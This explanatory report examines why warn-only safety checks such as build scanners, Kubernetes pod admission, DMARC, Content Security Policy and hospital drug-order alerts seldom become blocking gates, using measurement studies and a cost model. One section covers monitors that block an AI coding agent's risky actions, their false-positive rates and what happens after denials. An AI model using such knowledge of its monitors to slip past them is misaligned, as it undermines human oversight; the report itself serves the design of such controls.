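# Why warn-only safety checks often never become blocking gates

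## Warnings, blocks and the steps between them

When a software safety check finds a problem, it can either report the problem and let the work continue, or stop the work. Teams often introduce a new check as warn-only and intend to make it blocking once they trust it.

A team may add a security scanner to its build, the automatic process that compiles and tests each change to a program, without knowing how often the scanner will be wrong, so they make it a warning "for now". On GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, this takes one line of configuration, `allow_failure: true`, which lets the build succeed even when the scan fails. The setting stays in force until someone edits the file. The University of Zurich's *GitLab config* is an issue that a research tool filed automatically against one project that used this setting for a security scan of its dependencies (the outside code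 that a program relies on). The tool suggested changing the setting to `false`, because developers can otherwise miss or ignore what the scan finds.

GitLab's engineers made that change to a check that guards against releasing unintended changes to the rules of GitLab's code scanner. *Improve the usability of BAP in MRs* explains that the old setting was "easy to ignore" and that a change that failed the check could have reached production. The engineers also expected the check to fail in some ordinary situations, so the same edit added instructions for handling those failures.

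A *warn-only check* reports a problem but lets the action go ahead. It is also called an advisory or report-only check, or monitoring mode. A *blocking gate* stops the action until someone fixes the problem or a person with authority lets it proceed. In this report, *the switch* means changing a check from warn-only to blocking.

### From silent log to hard block

Several tools name the steps between doing nothing and refusing. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines in small units called pods, has a built-in security check for whether a new pod asks for privileges it should not have. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* lists three modes for this check. In "audit" mode, a violation adds a note to a log, and the person creating the pod sees nothing. In "warn" mode, that person gets a message. In "enforce" mode, the system rejects the pod. Administrators can move from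 warning to blocking gradually, because they can turn on any combination of the three modes, each at its own level of strictness. For example, they can reject the most dangerous pods while only warning about pods that miss a higher standard.

Sentinel, a policy checker from the company HashiCorp, adds a step that Kubernetes lacks. Companies use it with Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and databases from written instructions. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* sets out three of them:

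- **Advisory:** the policy may fail, and the user sees a warning or the system logs one. This is the default.
- **Soft mandatory:** the policy must pass unless someone overrides it.
- **Hard mandatory:** the policy must pass, and the only way round it is to remove the policy itself.

The middle level, soft mandatory, is close to a *soft block*, a gate that the person being checked can override, usually by giving a reason. Sentinel's version is somewhat stricter because only a user with the right permissions can override it. That user can explain the decision in a comment box, and the system records who chose to go ahead. Advisory mode is for "teaching users good habits". HashiCorp's example of a soft mandatory policy is a rule against setting up servers outside business hours, where an emergency might justify an exception. Its example for hard mandatory is a regulatory requirement that all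 database volumes be encrypted.

Semgrep, a commercial code scanner, has three modes, which differ mainly in who learns of a finding. In "Monitor" mode, findings appear on the scanner's dashboard and in any notifications its administrators have set up. In "Comment" mode, developers also see them beside the code change they have proposed. A finding from a rule in "Block" mode makes the scan fail, but this keeps the change from being merged only if the customer has configured the build system to require a passing scan.

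In all three products, the operator sets the enforcement mode separately from the rule. A Sentinel policy specifies what is forbidden but not what happens when a check fails, so the same policy can be a warning in one place and a hard block in another. Technically, changing a warning to a block is a small edit.

The edit that turns a warning into a block is small, but it has a much larger effect on the people whose code must pass the check. *Rethinking errors, warnings, and lints*, an essay by a former Google engineer who built programming tools there, points out that every body of code has more known flaws than anyone has time to fix. A team that blocks on one of them is declaring it more urgent than everything else the programmer could be doing. In return, the team gets a guarantee that no warning can give, however accurate. If code with a certain kind of security hole can't be released,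 reviewers can spend less attention looking for that hole.

### What the checks look at

**Static analysis** means finding problems in a program by reading its code without running it. Google's engineers describe a line of arithmetic in their own code that was written for 64-bit numbers but that programmers had also applied to 32-bit ones. The compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, still accepted the code, but part of the calculation cancelled itself out, so one piece of data no longer affected the result. A tool can recognise this pattern automatically, and Google fixed 31 instances of it while making its compiler treat the pattern as an error.

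Google's checks can run at several points. Some post comments during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed change, and developers can ignore these comments. Others run just before a change enters the shared code and can block it. The strictest run in the compiler, where a failure stops the program from building.

**Content Security Policy** protects website visitors from cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone smuggles a script into a page and the browser runs it with the same access as the site's own code. As Medley and West describe in *Content security policy*, the site sends the browser a list of permitted script sources, and the browser runs scripts from nowhere else. A browser cannot tell a smuggled script from a genuine one if both are written directly in the page, so the policy by default blocks all scripts written there. The site's developers have to move their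 own scripts into separate files or mark each one as permitted.

A site can make the policy warn-only by sending the list under a different header, a labelled line that accompanies the page. The browser then runs every script as before and reports the ones the policy would have stopped. A site can send both headers together to enforce an old policy while it tries out a stricter one. The warn-only header has no effect unless the site names a destination for the reports, according to the page *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* on MDN, the main reference work for web developers.

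**DMARC** deals with forged email, which is possible because anyone can type any address into a message's "From" line. Two older systems offer partial protection. SPF checks whether the message came from a server that the sending domain has authorised, and DKIM checks a digital signature. A message passes DMARC if at least one of these checks succeeds for the domain in the "From" line. The domain's owner (a bank, say) also publishes an instruction for messages that fail. The owner can use `p=none` to express no preference, `p=quarantine` to mark them as suspicious, or `p=reject` to have them treated as invalid. Companies that receive mail send the owner regular reports on the messages that used its domain.

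The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), defines "Monitoring Mode" as a domain at `p=none` whose owner receives the reports, and "Enforcement" as any stronger setting across the domain and its subdomains. The owner can also set a test flag to ask receivers to apply the policy one level below the published one. With DMARC, unlike the other checks here, the owner only requests the block and the receiver carries it out. The standard forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because the sender's policy is `p=reject`.

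**AI monitors** are models or classifiers that review what an AI agent does and flag or stop unsafe actions. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using other software. An *after-the-fact monitor* reviews actions the agent has already taken and can alert a person. A *pre-action monitor* decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that uses both blocks and warnings. A classifier can deny a risky command before it runs, but when a helper agent finishes a task with a suspicious record, the system passes on its results with a warning. The blocking classifier became the default on several plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

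### Counting the mistakes

All of these checks make errors, and there are several ways to count them. In an invented example, a scanner examines 10,000 code changes, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless changes | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| All changes | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all checked actions that are harmful, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The other 120 flags are *false alarms*, raised on harmless actions. While the scanner only warns, a developer spends time reading and dismissing each false alarm. Once the scanner blocks, each of those 120 flags stops a harmless action, which is called a *wrong block*.

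Some sources report a false-positive rate instead. Anthropic defines it as the fraction of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, which in the table is 120 of 9,900, or 1.2%. The same scanner therefore flags only 1.2% of harmless changes, even though 60% of its flags are wrong. The gap widens as harmful changes become rarer. If only 10 changes in 10,000 were harmful and the scanner's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, it would flag about 8 harmful changes and about 121 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 6%.

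Neither measure captures how developers react to warnings. Google measures this with the *effective false positive*, which is any report the user chose not to act on, whether or not it was technically correct. One of Google's checks flagged a real mistake in the way programmers called a text-formatting function, but they filed complaints every week that the check was wrong because they had misread its message. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message. A programmer may also accept a mistaken suggestion because it makes the code read better, and Google does not count that report against the check. In the table, suppose developers repair 60 of the 80 harmful changes, don't act on the other 20 reports because they misunderstand them, and tidy up 10 of the flagged harmless changes. The scanner then has 120 false alarms but 130 effective false positives.

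### Why teams start with a warning

A team cannot fill in a table like this until the check has run on the team's own work. The most obvious reason to begin with warnings is to take these measurements. Semgrep intends its Monitor mode for this purpose, letting security staff see how often a rule is right before any developer has to deal with it. First-time users get a default set of rules that all start in Monitor mode.

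Warnings also reveal legitimate activity that an organisation has forgotten or never knew about. Herr and Levine observe that in all but the simplest organisations, the owner of a domain can overlook a mail server or not know that some department has hired an outside firm to send messages in its name. Such mail fails authentication, so the check is working as designed, and a better check would not tell the owner about these senders. The reports can, because they show who is sending mail under the owner's name. The standard requires owners to repair these legitimate streams before they move to enforcement.

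Blocking too early can also do damage. The Kubernetes guide *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends turning on the audit and warn modes everywhere, at the level the administrator eventually wants to enforce, because they show what would fail "without breaking existing workloads". With email, the damage can reach people who had no part in the decision. Mailing lists often forward messages in a way that makes them fail DMARC. If a subscriber's mail provider rejects those messages, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and remove it. Herr and Levine therefore advise against `p=reject` for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. They recommend that owners who want it anyway first spend at least a month at `p=none`, then at least another month at `p=quarantine`, and compare the results.

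It is also possible to learn these things without a warning period. Google tries never to show compiler warnings because it has repeatedly found that developers ignore them. Its engineers run a proposed compiler check on the company's entire codebase, fix every instance it finds, and then enable the check as an error. This requires automated repairs and control over all the code. The owner of an email domain can't see all of its mail in the same way and depends on reports from other companies.

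Everyone who recommends starting with a warning seems to expect the warning stage to end. *Rethinking errors, warnings, and lints* states the rule that if a check only informs at one stage of the work, a later stage must block on the same problem, or the problem will remain. But the advice on when to start blocking depends on how someone feels about the check. Semgrep's customers are told to change a rule's mode as they "develop confidence" in it. Medley and West tell site owners to enforce a policy once they are satisfied with it, and Herr and Levine use much the same condition for email, adding that it may take many months to meet. A check that nobody revisits keeps warning. Sentinel policies are advisory unless an operator chooses otherwise, and receivers treat a DMARC record that requests reports but names no policy as `p=none`.

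## How often checks move from warning to blocking

Outsiders can measure how often two of the checks introduced above move from warning to blocking. Websites send their content policies to every visitor, and email domain owners publish their DMARC records publicly, so researchers can collect these settings repeatedly and see which ones changed. Code scanners are harder to study because the setting that makes them block is often in a company's private build system.

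### Websites that tested a policy

In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues followed 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018, using the headers that the Internet Archive saves with its copies of web pages. To find sites that had stayed popular throughout, they started with every site that ranked among the 50,000 most visited on at least one day of every month. They sorted these by average rank and kept the top 10,000 that the Archive had copies of. They checked one saved copy of each site's home page per day. If a day had no copy, they assumed that the policy had not changed since the previous copy.

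Over the seven years, 449 of these sites used report-only mode to test a policy that restricted page content, for example with a list of permitted script sources. More than half of them never went on to enforce any policy. Roth and colleagues put the number at 251 (56%) in their introduction and 233 (52%) in their detailed results. The second figure fits their breakdown of the remaining sites.

Of the 216 sites that went on to enforce a policy, 130 enforced one that restricted content. The other 86 enforced something different from what they had tested, using the mechanism only for simpler jobs such as making browsers fetch images and scripts over encrypted connections. AliExpress, a shopping site, began testing a content policy in September 2015 and at one point permitted 35 outside sites, but it ended up enforcing only the encryption rule. So 130 of 449 sites, or 29%, went from warning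 about a behaviour to blocking the same kind of behaviour.

Some limits of the method make this figure too low. A site that began testing in late 2018 and enforced its policy a year later counts as one that never switched. So does a site that protected only its login page, because the researchers looked at home pages. They also couldn't see policies written into the page itself, since the Archive removes them. When they visited the live sites in 2019, 6.4% of those with a policy set it only this way. Other limits make the figure too high. The Archive had copies for an average of 1,031 of the 2,557 days, so a site could have tried report-only mode for a week and given up without appearing among the 449. Sites that stay popular for seven years also probably have more engineers than most.

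The switch could also take years, and it did not always last. Airbnb started testing in November 2014 and enforced a policy the following May, but turned it off after eight days and back on two weeks later. For most of the next three years, the policy allowed scripts from any site with an encrypted connection, which gave almost no protection. Airbnb settled on a limited list of sources in March 2018. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, tried 29 versions of an enforced policy, moved back to report-only mode in September 2018 and dropped the policy in November.

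Pinterest moved to blocking more easily. It tested for five months in 2014 and then enforced a policy with 15 permitted sites. This policy still allowed scripts written directly in the page, but in 2017 Pinterest began marking its own scripts with one-time codes, which closed that gap in modern browsers. GitHub enforced a policy from November 2013, never allowed unmarked scripts in the page, and later cut its list of script sources to a single address.

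Most sites that enforced a policy were less strict than GitHub. At the end of 2018, almost 90% of enforced script policies still allowed scripts written directly in the page, including those injected by attackers. Only 216 of the 1,233 sites that enforced a policy at some point had first tested a content policy in report-only mode.

### How defaults distort the count

Two older crawls covered far more sites over shorter periods. For *Why Is CSP Failing?* (2014), Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson visited the million most popular sites every week from December 2012. In March 2014 they found 815 sites enforcing a policy and 35 in report-only mode. The only site in the top 10,000 that they saw switch from report-only mode to enforcement was DNB, a Norwegian financial company, which collected reports for eight months first. Its policy allowed 74 sources as well as scripts written in the page,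 and Weissbacher and colleagues judged it little better than no policy.

*Content Security Problems?* (Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi, 2016) repeated the exercise two years later and found 3,220 sites enforcing a policy and 5,016 in report-only mode, with 103 doing both. The enforcing share had dropped from 96% to 40%, but this is weak evidence that site owners had become more cautious, because software defaults affected both figures. Of the report-only sites, 3,432 were online shops built on Shopify, which sent the same report-only policy for all of them, and many of the owners may not have known they had one. In 2014, defaults had instead raised the enforcing share, since 587 of the 850 sites with a policy ran phpMyAdmin or ownCloud, which come with a policy turned on.

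Calzavara and colleagues also found that 26 sites switched from report-only to enforcement between March and June 2016, while 6 switched the other way. If none of the 26 were Shopify shops, they made up 1.6% of the 1,584 non-Shopify report-only sites, or about half a percent a month.

Policies have become more common since then. About 10% of the sites that Roth and colleagues followed were enforcing a content policy at the end of 2018, while CentralCSP, which scans websites for security headers, finds a policy on 22.0% of domains. The samples differ, and a count of policies doesn't show how many owners went from testing to enforcing.

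### Email domains in 2026

Several people have counted email DMARC policies this year and reached quite different totals. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, scanned the million most popular domains on 18 July and found 458,467 with a DMARC record. Of these, 46.9% enforced it for all failing mail, down 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Report URI found a similar split, with 51.4% of sites that publish a record in monitoring mode.

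For *The State of DMARC 2026*, Chenard (2026) scanned the top 100,000 domains in August and found that 64.0% of those with a DMARC record enforced their policy. Chenard runs Palisade, an email authentication company. Anyone can check the count, since the records are public and Palisade has released its domain list and data. Enforcement was highest in the top 1,000 domains, at 83.4%, and fell to 57.4% among those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. DMARCguard (2026) went much further down the ranking, to 5.5 million domains, and found a DMARC record on 30.4% of them and an enforced policy on 12.8%. About 42% of the domains with a record therefore enforced their policy.

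| Source | Domains scanned | Share of publishers that enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Chenard | Top 1,000 | 83.4% |
| Chenard | Top 100,000 | 64.0% |
| Chenard | Ranks 90,000 to 100,000 | 57.4% |
| Berezin | Top 1 million | 46.9% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 42% |

All these scans used Tranco, a public ranking of popular domains, and most of the disagreement comes from how far down the ranking they went. Differences in definition explain less of it. The old version of the standard let an owner apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail, and Berezin doesn't count domains that do this as enforcing. The same rule would have lowered Chenard's figure only from 64.0% to 61.3%. A stricter definition would lower it much further. Red Sift (2026), which measured the largest organisations in 49 US states and the District of Columbia, treats only `p=reject` as full enforcement, and 35.6% of Chenard's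 publishers meet that standard.

The totals also include domains for which blocking carries almost no risk. Chenard's counts imply that about 80% of publishers without a mail server for incoming messages enforce their policy, compared with 62.8% of those that have one. Many publishers without such a server probably send no mail either, so enforcement can't block any legitimate messages from them.

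Some domains in monitoring mode receive no reports. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) describes a scan made a day later, in which 20.7% of publishers had given no address for reports and so could not learn from monitoring. The problem is worse among domains at `p=none`, which need the reports most. In the earlier scan, 6,859 of these 20,787 domains, or a third, had no usable address. Having an address also doesn't prove that anyone reads the reports.

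Berezin found that the most common DMARC record is `p=none` with nothing after it. Together with a version that lacks the final semicolon, it accounts for 90,746 domains, about a fifth of all publishers. Berezin thinks owners copied these records to satisfy a checklist, since in 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have some DMARC record. Such owners may never have planned to enforce anything. One reader who runs mail servers for his family told Berezin he had considered `p=quarantine`, but feared it would worsen his delivery problems and had no time to process reports.

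### The share still warning and the rate of leaving

These percentages give the share of domains in warning mode on a particular day, not the rate at which domains leave it. Suppose that 1,000 domains start monitoring each month, and that 3% of those still monitoring switch to enforcement each month. When the 24th group joins, about 496 domains in the first group are still monitoring, as are all 1,000 in the newest. Across all 24 groups, about 17,286 of 24,000 domains, or 72%, are still monitoring. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that most owners never switch, yet half of any group does so within 23 months.

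The table shows the same example at 3% and at half that rate.

| | 3% switch each month | 1.5% switch each month |
|---|---|---|
| Time for half of a group to switch | 23 months | 46 months |
| Still monitoring after 24 months | 72% | 85% |
| Still monitoring after 60 months | 47% | 66% |

The lower rate is close to a measured one. In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. On the first day, 19,625 of them were collecting reports without full enforcement. Most of these were at `p=none`, but some enforced a policy on the main domain and exempted its subdomains. Eight months later, 1,257 of the 19,625 had policies that requested at least quarantine for all failing mail, and another 968 had policies that requested rejection for all of it. Together that is 11.3%, or about 1.5% a month.

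At a steady 1.5% a month, about 60% of a group would have switched after five years. The real rate probably slows down, because the owners who find switching easiest go first. Länge and colleagues also list at least 244 domains that returned from enforcement to monitoring during the eight-month study, including 80 that both adopted and dropped quarantine in that time.

Owners who collected reports were more likely to switch. Of the 8,508 domains that were monitoring without a report address, 271 (about 3%) went straight to enforcement by the routes that Länge and colleagues list. Rarer routes would add some more, but probably not enough to reach 11%. This doesn't prove that the reports caused the switch, since owners who set up reporting may simply care more about the outcome. Many owners also tighten their policy without reports. APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024)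 describes a comparison of DMARC records from 2022 and 2023, drawn from a scan of 280 million domains. Of the domains that tightened their policy, 35.8% had no address for the regular reports. About 29,000 records had useless report addresses because nobody had replaced the placeholders.

New domains can change the share at `p=none` even if no existing domain switches. In the APNIC comparison, that share fell from 67.7% to 55.5% of publishers in a year, but most of the change came from new publishers that started with a stricter policy. Existing owners seemed little inclined to change theirs. Länge and colleagues also found that 37% of the 4,069 domains that acquired a valid record during their study skipped the warning stage and began with full enforcement. Some of these may have had a record all along and been unreachable on the first day.

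The opposite happened in 2024, when the enforcing share fell from 18% to less than 14% within a year during a surge of new records, according to the security news site Dark Reading. The number of enforcing domains may still have risen if the number of publishers grew by a third or more. The small decline that Berezin measured in July 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason.

### Code scanners in build pipelines

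Most research on code scanners has not measured how many projects let a scanner fail the build, or how many started with warnings and later switched to blocking. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development*, a 2023 paper, notes that researchers have tended to study each quality practice in isolation. For example, Beller and colleagues looked at how common scanners are in open-source projects, and Rausch and colleagues analysed why builds fail.

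*How Open Source Projects use Static Code Analysis Tools in Continuous Integration* (2017) comes closer. It covers 20 Java projects that used a shared build service, and compares the kinds of issue that fail a build with the kinds that only raise a warning. But 20 projects are too few to estimate how common blocking is across the industry.

*Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (2025) is more recent and covers more projects, 321 on GitHub that use a popular commercial scanner, but it measures how they set their "quality gate", the conditions that code must meet to pass. Among the 265 projects whose settings were visible, 75% used their organisation's default gate. The study also found that 55% of projects relied on the product's built-in conditions, while 45% had customised them. These figures don't show what happens to code that fails. As with Semgrep's "Block" mode, that depends on the project's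 build settings, so a strict quality gate can still work as a warning.

Even a good count of blocking scanners would again describe only one point in time. Public projects keep old versions of their build files, so researchers could measure the switch from warning to blocking directly. They could count how often a line such as GitLab's `allow_failure: true` disappears and check how long it had been there.

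### How far "rarely" is justified

Website content policies appear to move from warning to blocking only rarely. Most of the sites that tested a policy did not go on to block the same content, even though they were popular and had up to seven years to do so. However, the evidence is old, and browsers have since gained better ways to mark trusted scripts.

For email, the claim holds for any single month but not over several years. It also depends on which domain owners are counted. An owner at `p=none` who collects no reports never ran a trial, so it is hard to say that one failed. Without those domains, 73% of the publishers in Chenard's sample enforce their policy. That figure includes some that enforced it from the start and so never switched.

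Large organisations seem to enforce most often, judging by the 83.4% rate in the top 1,000. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard also found that 76.0% of publishers whose mail passes through a specialist security gateway enforce, compared with 62.1% of those using Google's mail service. The gateway itself may not be the reason, since publishers that use one may have more staff or more interest in security.

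It is still a guess that code scanners rarely move from warning to blocking. Projects seem to tell developers how to use a scanner more often than they require new code to pass it. That fits the claim, but it doesn't show how many projects ever meant to block code that fails.

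## False alarms and the cost of a wrong block

Some teams are right to leave a check on warn-only. A wrong block usually does more harm than a false alarm that someone can dismiss, so a check can be accurate enough for warnings but not for blocking.

The invented scanner from earlier flagged 200 of 10,000 code changes, of which 80 were harmful and 120 were harmless. Developers fixed 60 of the 80 harmful changes after seeing the warnings. Suppose that a harmful change takes five hours to clean up if it gets through, a wrong block wastes one hour, and a warning takes five minutes to read. As a warning, the scanner saves 300 hours of cleanup and takes about 17 hours of reading. As a gate, it would also stop the other 20 harmful changes and save another 100 hours, but its 120 wrong blocks would waste 120 hours, so this team should keep the warning.

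### When blocking pays

The same comparison works for a single flag, using four quantities:

- *p* is the precision, the chance that the flagged action is harmful.
- *H* is the cost of the harm if it happens.
- *B* is the cost of a wrong block.
- *h* is the chance that a warning alone would have stopped the harm.

If the flag is right, blocking prevents a harm of size *H*. A warning would have prevented it anyway with probability *h*, so the block adds only (1 − *h*)*H*. If the flag is wrong, the block costs *B*. Weighting each case by its probability, blocking pays when

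*p*(1 − *h*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*B*

or, after rearranging, when

*H*/*B* > (1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *h*))

For the scanner, *p* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.75, so the right-hand side is 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.25), which is 6. Blocking would be justified only if a harmful change did more than six times as much damage as a wrong block, and in the example it did only five times as much.

The more often people respond to warnings, the less a block adds. If the developers had ignored every warning, *h* would be zero and the break-even point would drop from 6 wrong blocks to 1.5. A team whose warnings get no response therefore has a stronger case for blocking, other things being equal. But people may be ignoring the warnings because most of them are wrong, in which case *p* is also low.

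The rule leaves out the time it takes to read the check's message. Someone has to read it whether the check warns or blocks, so this time mostly cancels out, although it matters when a team decides whether to run the check at all. The rule also leaves out the harm from changes the check misses. The scanner misses 20 harmful changes under either setting, so this harm cancels out too, unless reviewers trust the gate and review less carefully.

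Some of the rule's other simplifications are more serious. It uses one average figure for the harm from a wrong block, but a wrong block during an emergency can do far more harm than the same block at a quiet time. It also assumes that nobody bypasses the gate and that correct blocks do no harm, though even a justified refusal can delay other work.

### A gate for an AI agent

The scanner's task was easy because as many as one change in a hundred was harmful. Suppose instead that an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The true rate will vary with the agent and the task. Suppose also that a gate catches 83% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rates Anthropic measured for the classifier in its coding agent.

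| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

The precision is 83 out of about 4,083, or 2%. For *h*, the example uses 0.136, from Anthropic's testing of people who review an agent's commands by hand. At that rate, warnings alone would have stopped about 11 of the 83 harmful actions. The gate therefore prevents about 72 harms that a warning would not have, but it also wrongly blocks 4,000 actions. Blocking is worthwhile only if one harm is worse than about 56 wrong blocks.

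Whether that is a high bar depends on *B*. The next table shows the smallest harm that justifies blocking, for several base rates and three possible costs of a wrong block. It gives both the harm and the cost in working time.

| Harmful actions | Precision | Break-even, in wrong blocks | If a wrong block costs 6 seconds | If it costs 5 minutes | If it costs 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.6 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
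| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 5.6 | 33 seconds | 28 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 56 | 6 minutes | 4.6 hours | 112 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 558 | 56 minutes | 46 hours | 1,116 hours |

The base rate and *B* affect the break-even point far more than the catch rate does. Catching every harmful action would lower it only from 56 wrong blocks to 46, and catching 70% would raise it to 66. It rises tenfold if harmful actions become ten times rarer or if each wrong block costs ten times as much. It is also proportional to the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, so halving that share from 0.4% to 0.2% would halve the break-even point.

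The two quantities that matter most are the base rate, which is harder to know, and *B*, which is easier to change. When Anthropic's classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. A wrong block usually leads to one retry and takes no human time. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If no one is available, the system ends the process, and that wrong block may waste hours of work.

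If every wrong block ended the session, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would make long tasks impractical. An agent that took 500 harmless actions would have a 13% chance of finishing, assuming the errors were independent. If it could retry after a block, the same agent would face about two wrong blocks and probably finish.

### What developers say they tolerate

Developers ask for much better precision than 2%. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) sent a survey to 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 replies. They asked what false-positive rate developers would accept, at most, from a tool that looks for problems in code. This rate is the share of the tool's results that are wrong, or one minus the precision, and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%.

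| Share of results that may be wrong | Equivalent precision | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 15% | 85% | 47% |
| 20% | 80% | 24% |

Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to aim for false alarms to make up no more than 15–20% of all alarms. To reach 15% when one action in 10,000 is harmful, the gate in the example would have to stop about 15 harmless actions per million instead of 4,000. With its present error rates, it would reach 15% only if about one action in 38 were harmful.

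These are stated preferences from one company, and fewer than a fifth of those invited replied. The answers also depend on how the question was framed. When developers had to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems, they split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false alarms. But when they ranked what annoyed them about these tools, false alarms came third of 15 complaints and missed problems second to last. Developers see every false alarm, but a missed problem may surface only months later, as a bug that someone else has to deal with.

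The survey didn't ask separately about tools that block, but Google sets a stricter limit on false positives for checks that break the build than for checks that comment during review. By the cost rule, a check that satisfies most developers is usually good enough to block. Even at 85% precision, which slightly fewer than half of them would accept, and with an *h* of 0.75, blocking is worthwhile once a harm is about 0.7 times as bad as a wrong block. Checks for rare but very serious harms are more difficult, because blocking can be worthwhile even when nearly every block is wrong, and the people blocked will mostly see the tool make mistakes.

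### A block that worked and caused delays

The best evidence on what changes when a warning becomes a block comes from hospitals. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania phoned clinicians who had ordered both, but some continued to prescribe them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial in which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues tested a stronger measure.

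The trial began in August 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a group whose ordering system refused the second drug, and 986 to a group that got only the usual phone call. Nearly all were resident physicians, and the rest were nurse practitioners. The refusal appeared in a pop-up window that described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need".

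Clinicians could override the alert by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says that overriding the alert was inconvenient on purpose.

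The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the blocked group did not reorder after 111 of 194 alerts, or 57%. In the other group, they did not reorder in 20 of the 148 cases that would have set off an alert, or 13.5%. The reordering rate was therefore 43% in the blocked group, half the 86% in the other group. Strom and Schinnar describe the blocked group as 88% less likely to reorder, after adjusting for differences between clinicians, but that figure fits the reduction in the odds of reordering and overstates the reduction in likelihood.

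The trial had nearly 2,000 participants, but the result rests on 194 alerts involving 55 clinicians and 52 patients, and 148 cases in the other group involving 45 clinicians and 44 patients. The ten-minute limit may also have made the block look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist's call could have come later and still changed the prescription. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily less well, although the two groups still differed at the end.

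The block delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, needed it to prevent an infection and did not get it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. All four needed the drug they were denied, and their clinicians could have phoned to get it, but an override reduces the harm from a wrong block only if people use it in time.

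The university's ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, after about six months. The board had at first doubted that it was ethical to withhold the alert from half the clinicians, because it was sure the alert would work. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended effects every month, and they found the four delays through these checks. The hospitals continued the pharmacists' phone calls.

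Accounts differ on whether the block hurt anyone. Strom told HealthExec's *AIM Feature* that the intervention "later caused harm", while Penn Medicine announced that none of the four patients came to harm. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board was therefore reacting to risk, which is reasonable because three days without a blood thinner can seriously harm a patient.

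If clinicians in the blocked group had behaved like the others, they would have avoided about 26 orders after an alert, instead of 111. The block therefore prevented about 85 more orders and caused four delays, or about 21 prevented orders for each delay. Under the cost rule, it was worthwhile if preventing 21 orders avoided more harm than one delay risked. Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether it did, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many of them bled, so the trial did not measure *H*.

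### Other hard stops in medicine

Researchers at Yale later reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, which they defined as alerts that prevent an action altogether or require a third party to allow it. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 79% of the studies that measured how clinicians worked found an improvement. It also gives 88% for improved outcomes, but its more detailed figures are less favourable: 11 of 15 studies found better delivery of care, and only half of those that looked at patients' health found a benefit.

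Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, which a clinician can pass by giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three studies and equally well in the fourth. None of the four compared how often each kind led to an adverse event, so it's unclear from them whether the extra compliance outweighed any added harm.

The review also found that people get round gates. Ten of the studies covered user acceptance, and three of those found it was poor. In one, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Doctors stopped using that type of note and recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. A gate that people evade with false values can leave an organisation worse informed than a warning would, because its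 records then contain deliberate errors. Acceptance was better where designers had involved users and responded quickly to complaints, and one study attributed good acceptance to how rarely its alerts appeared.

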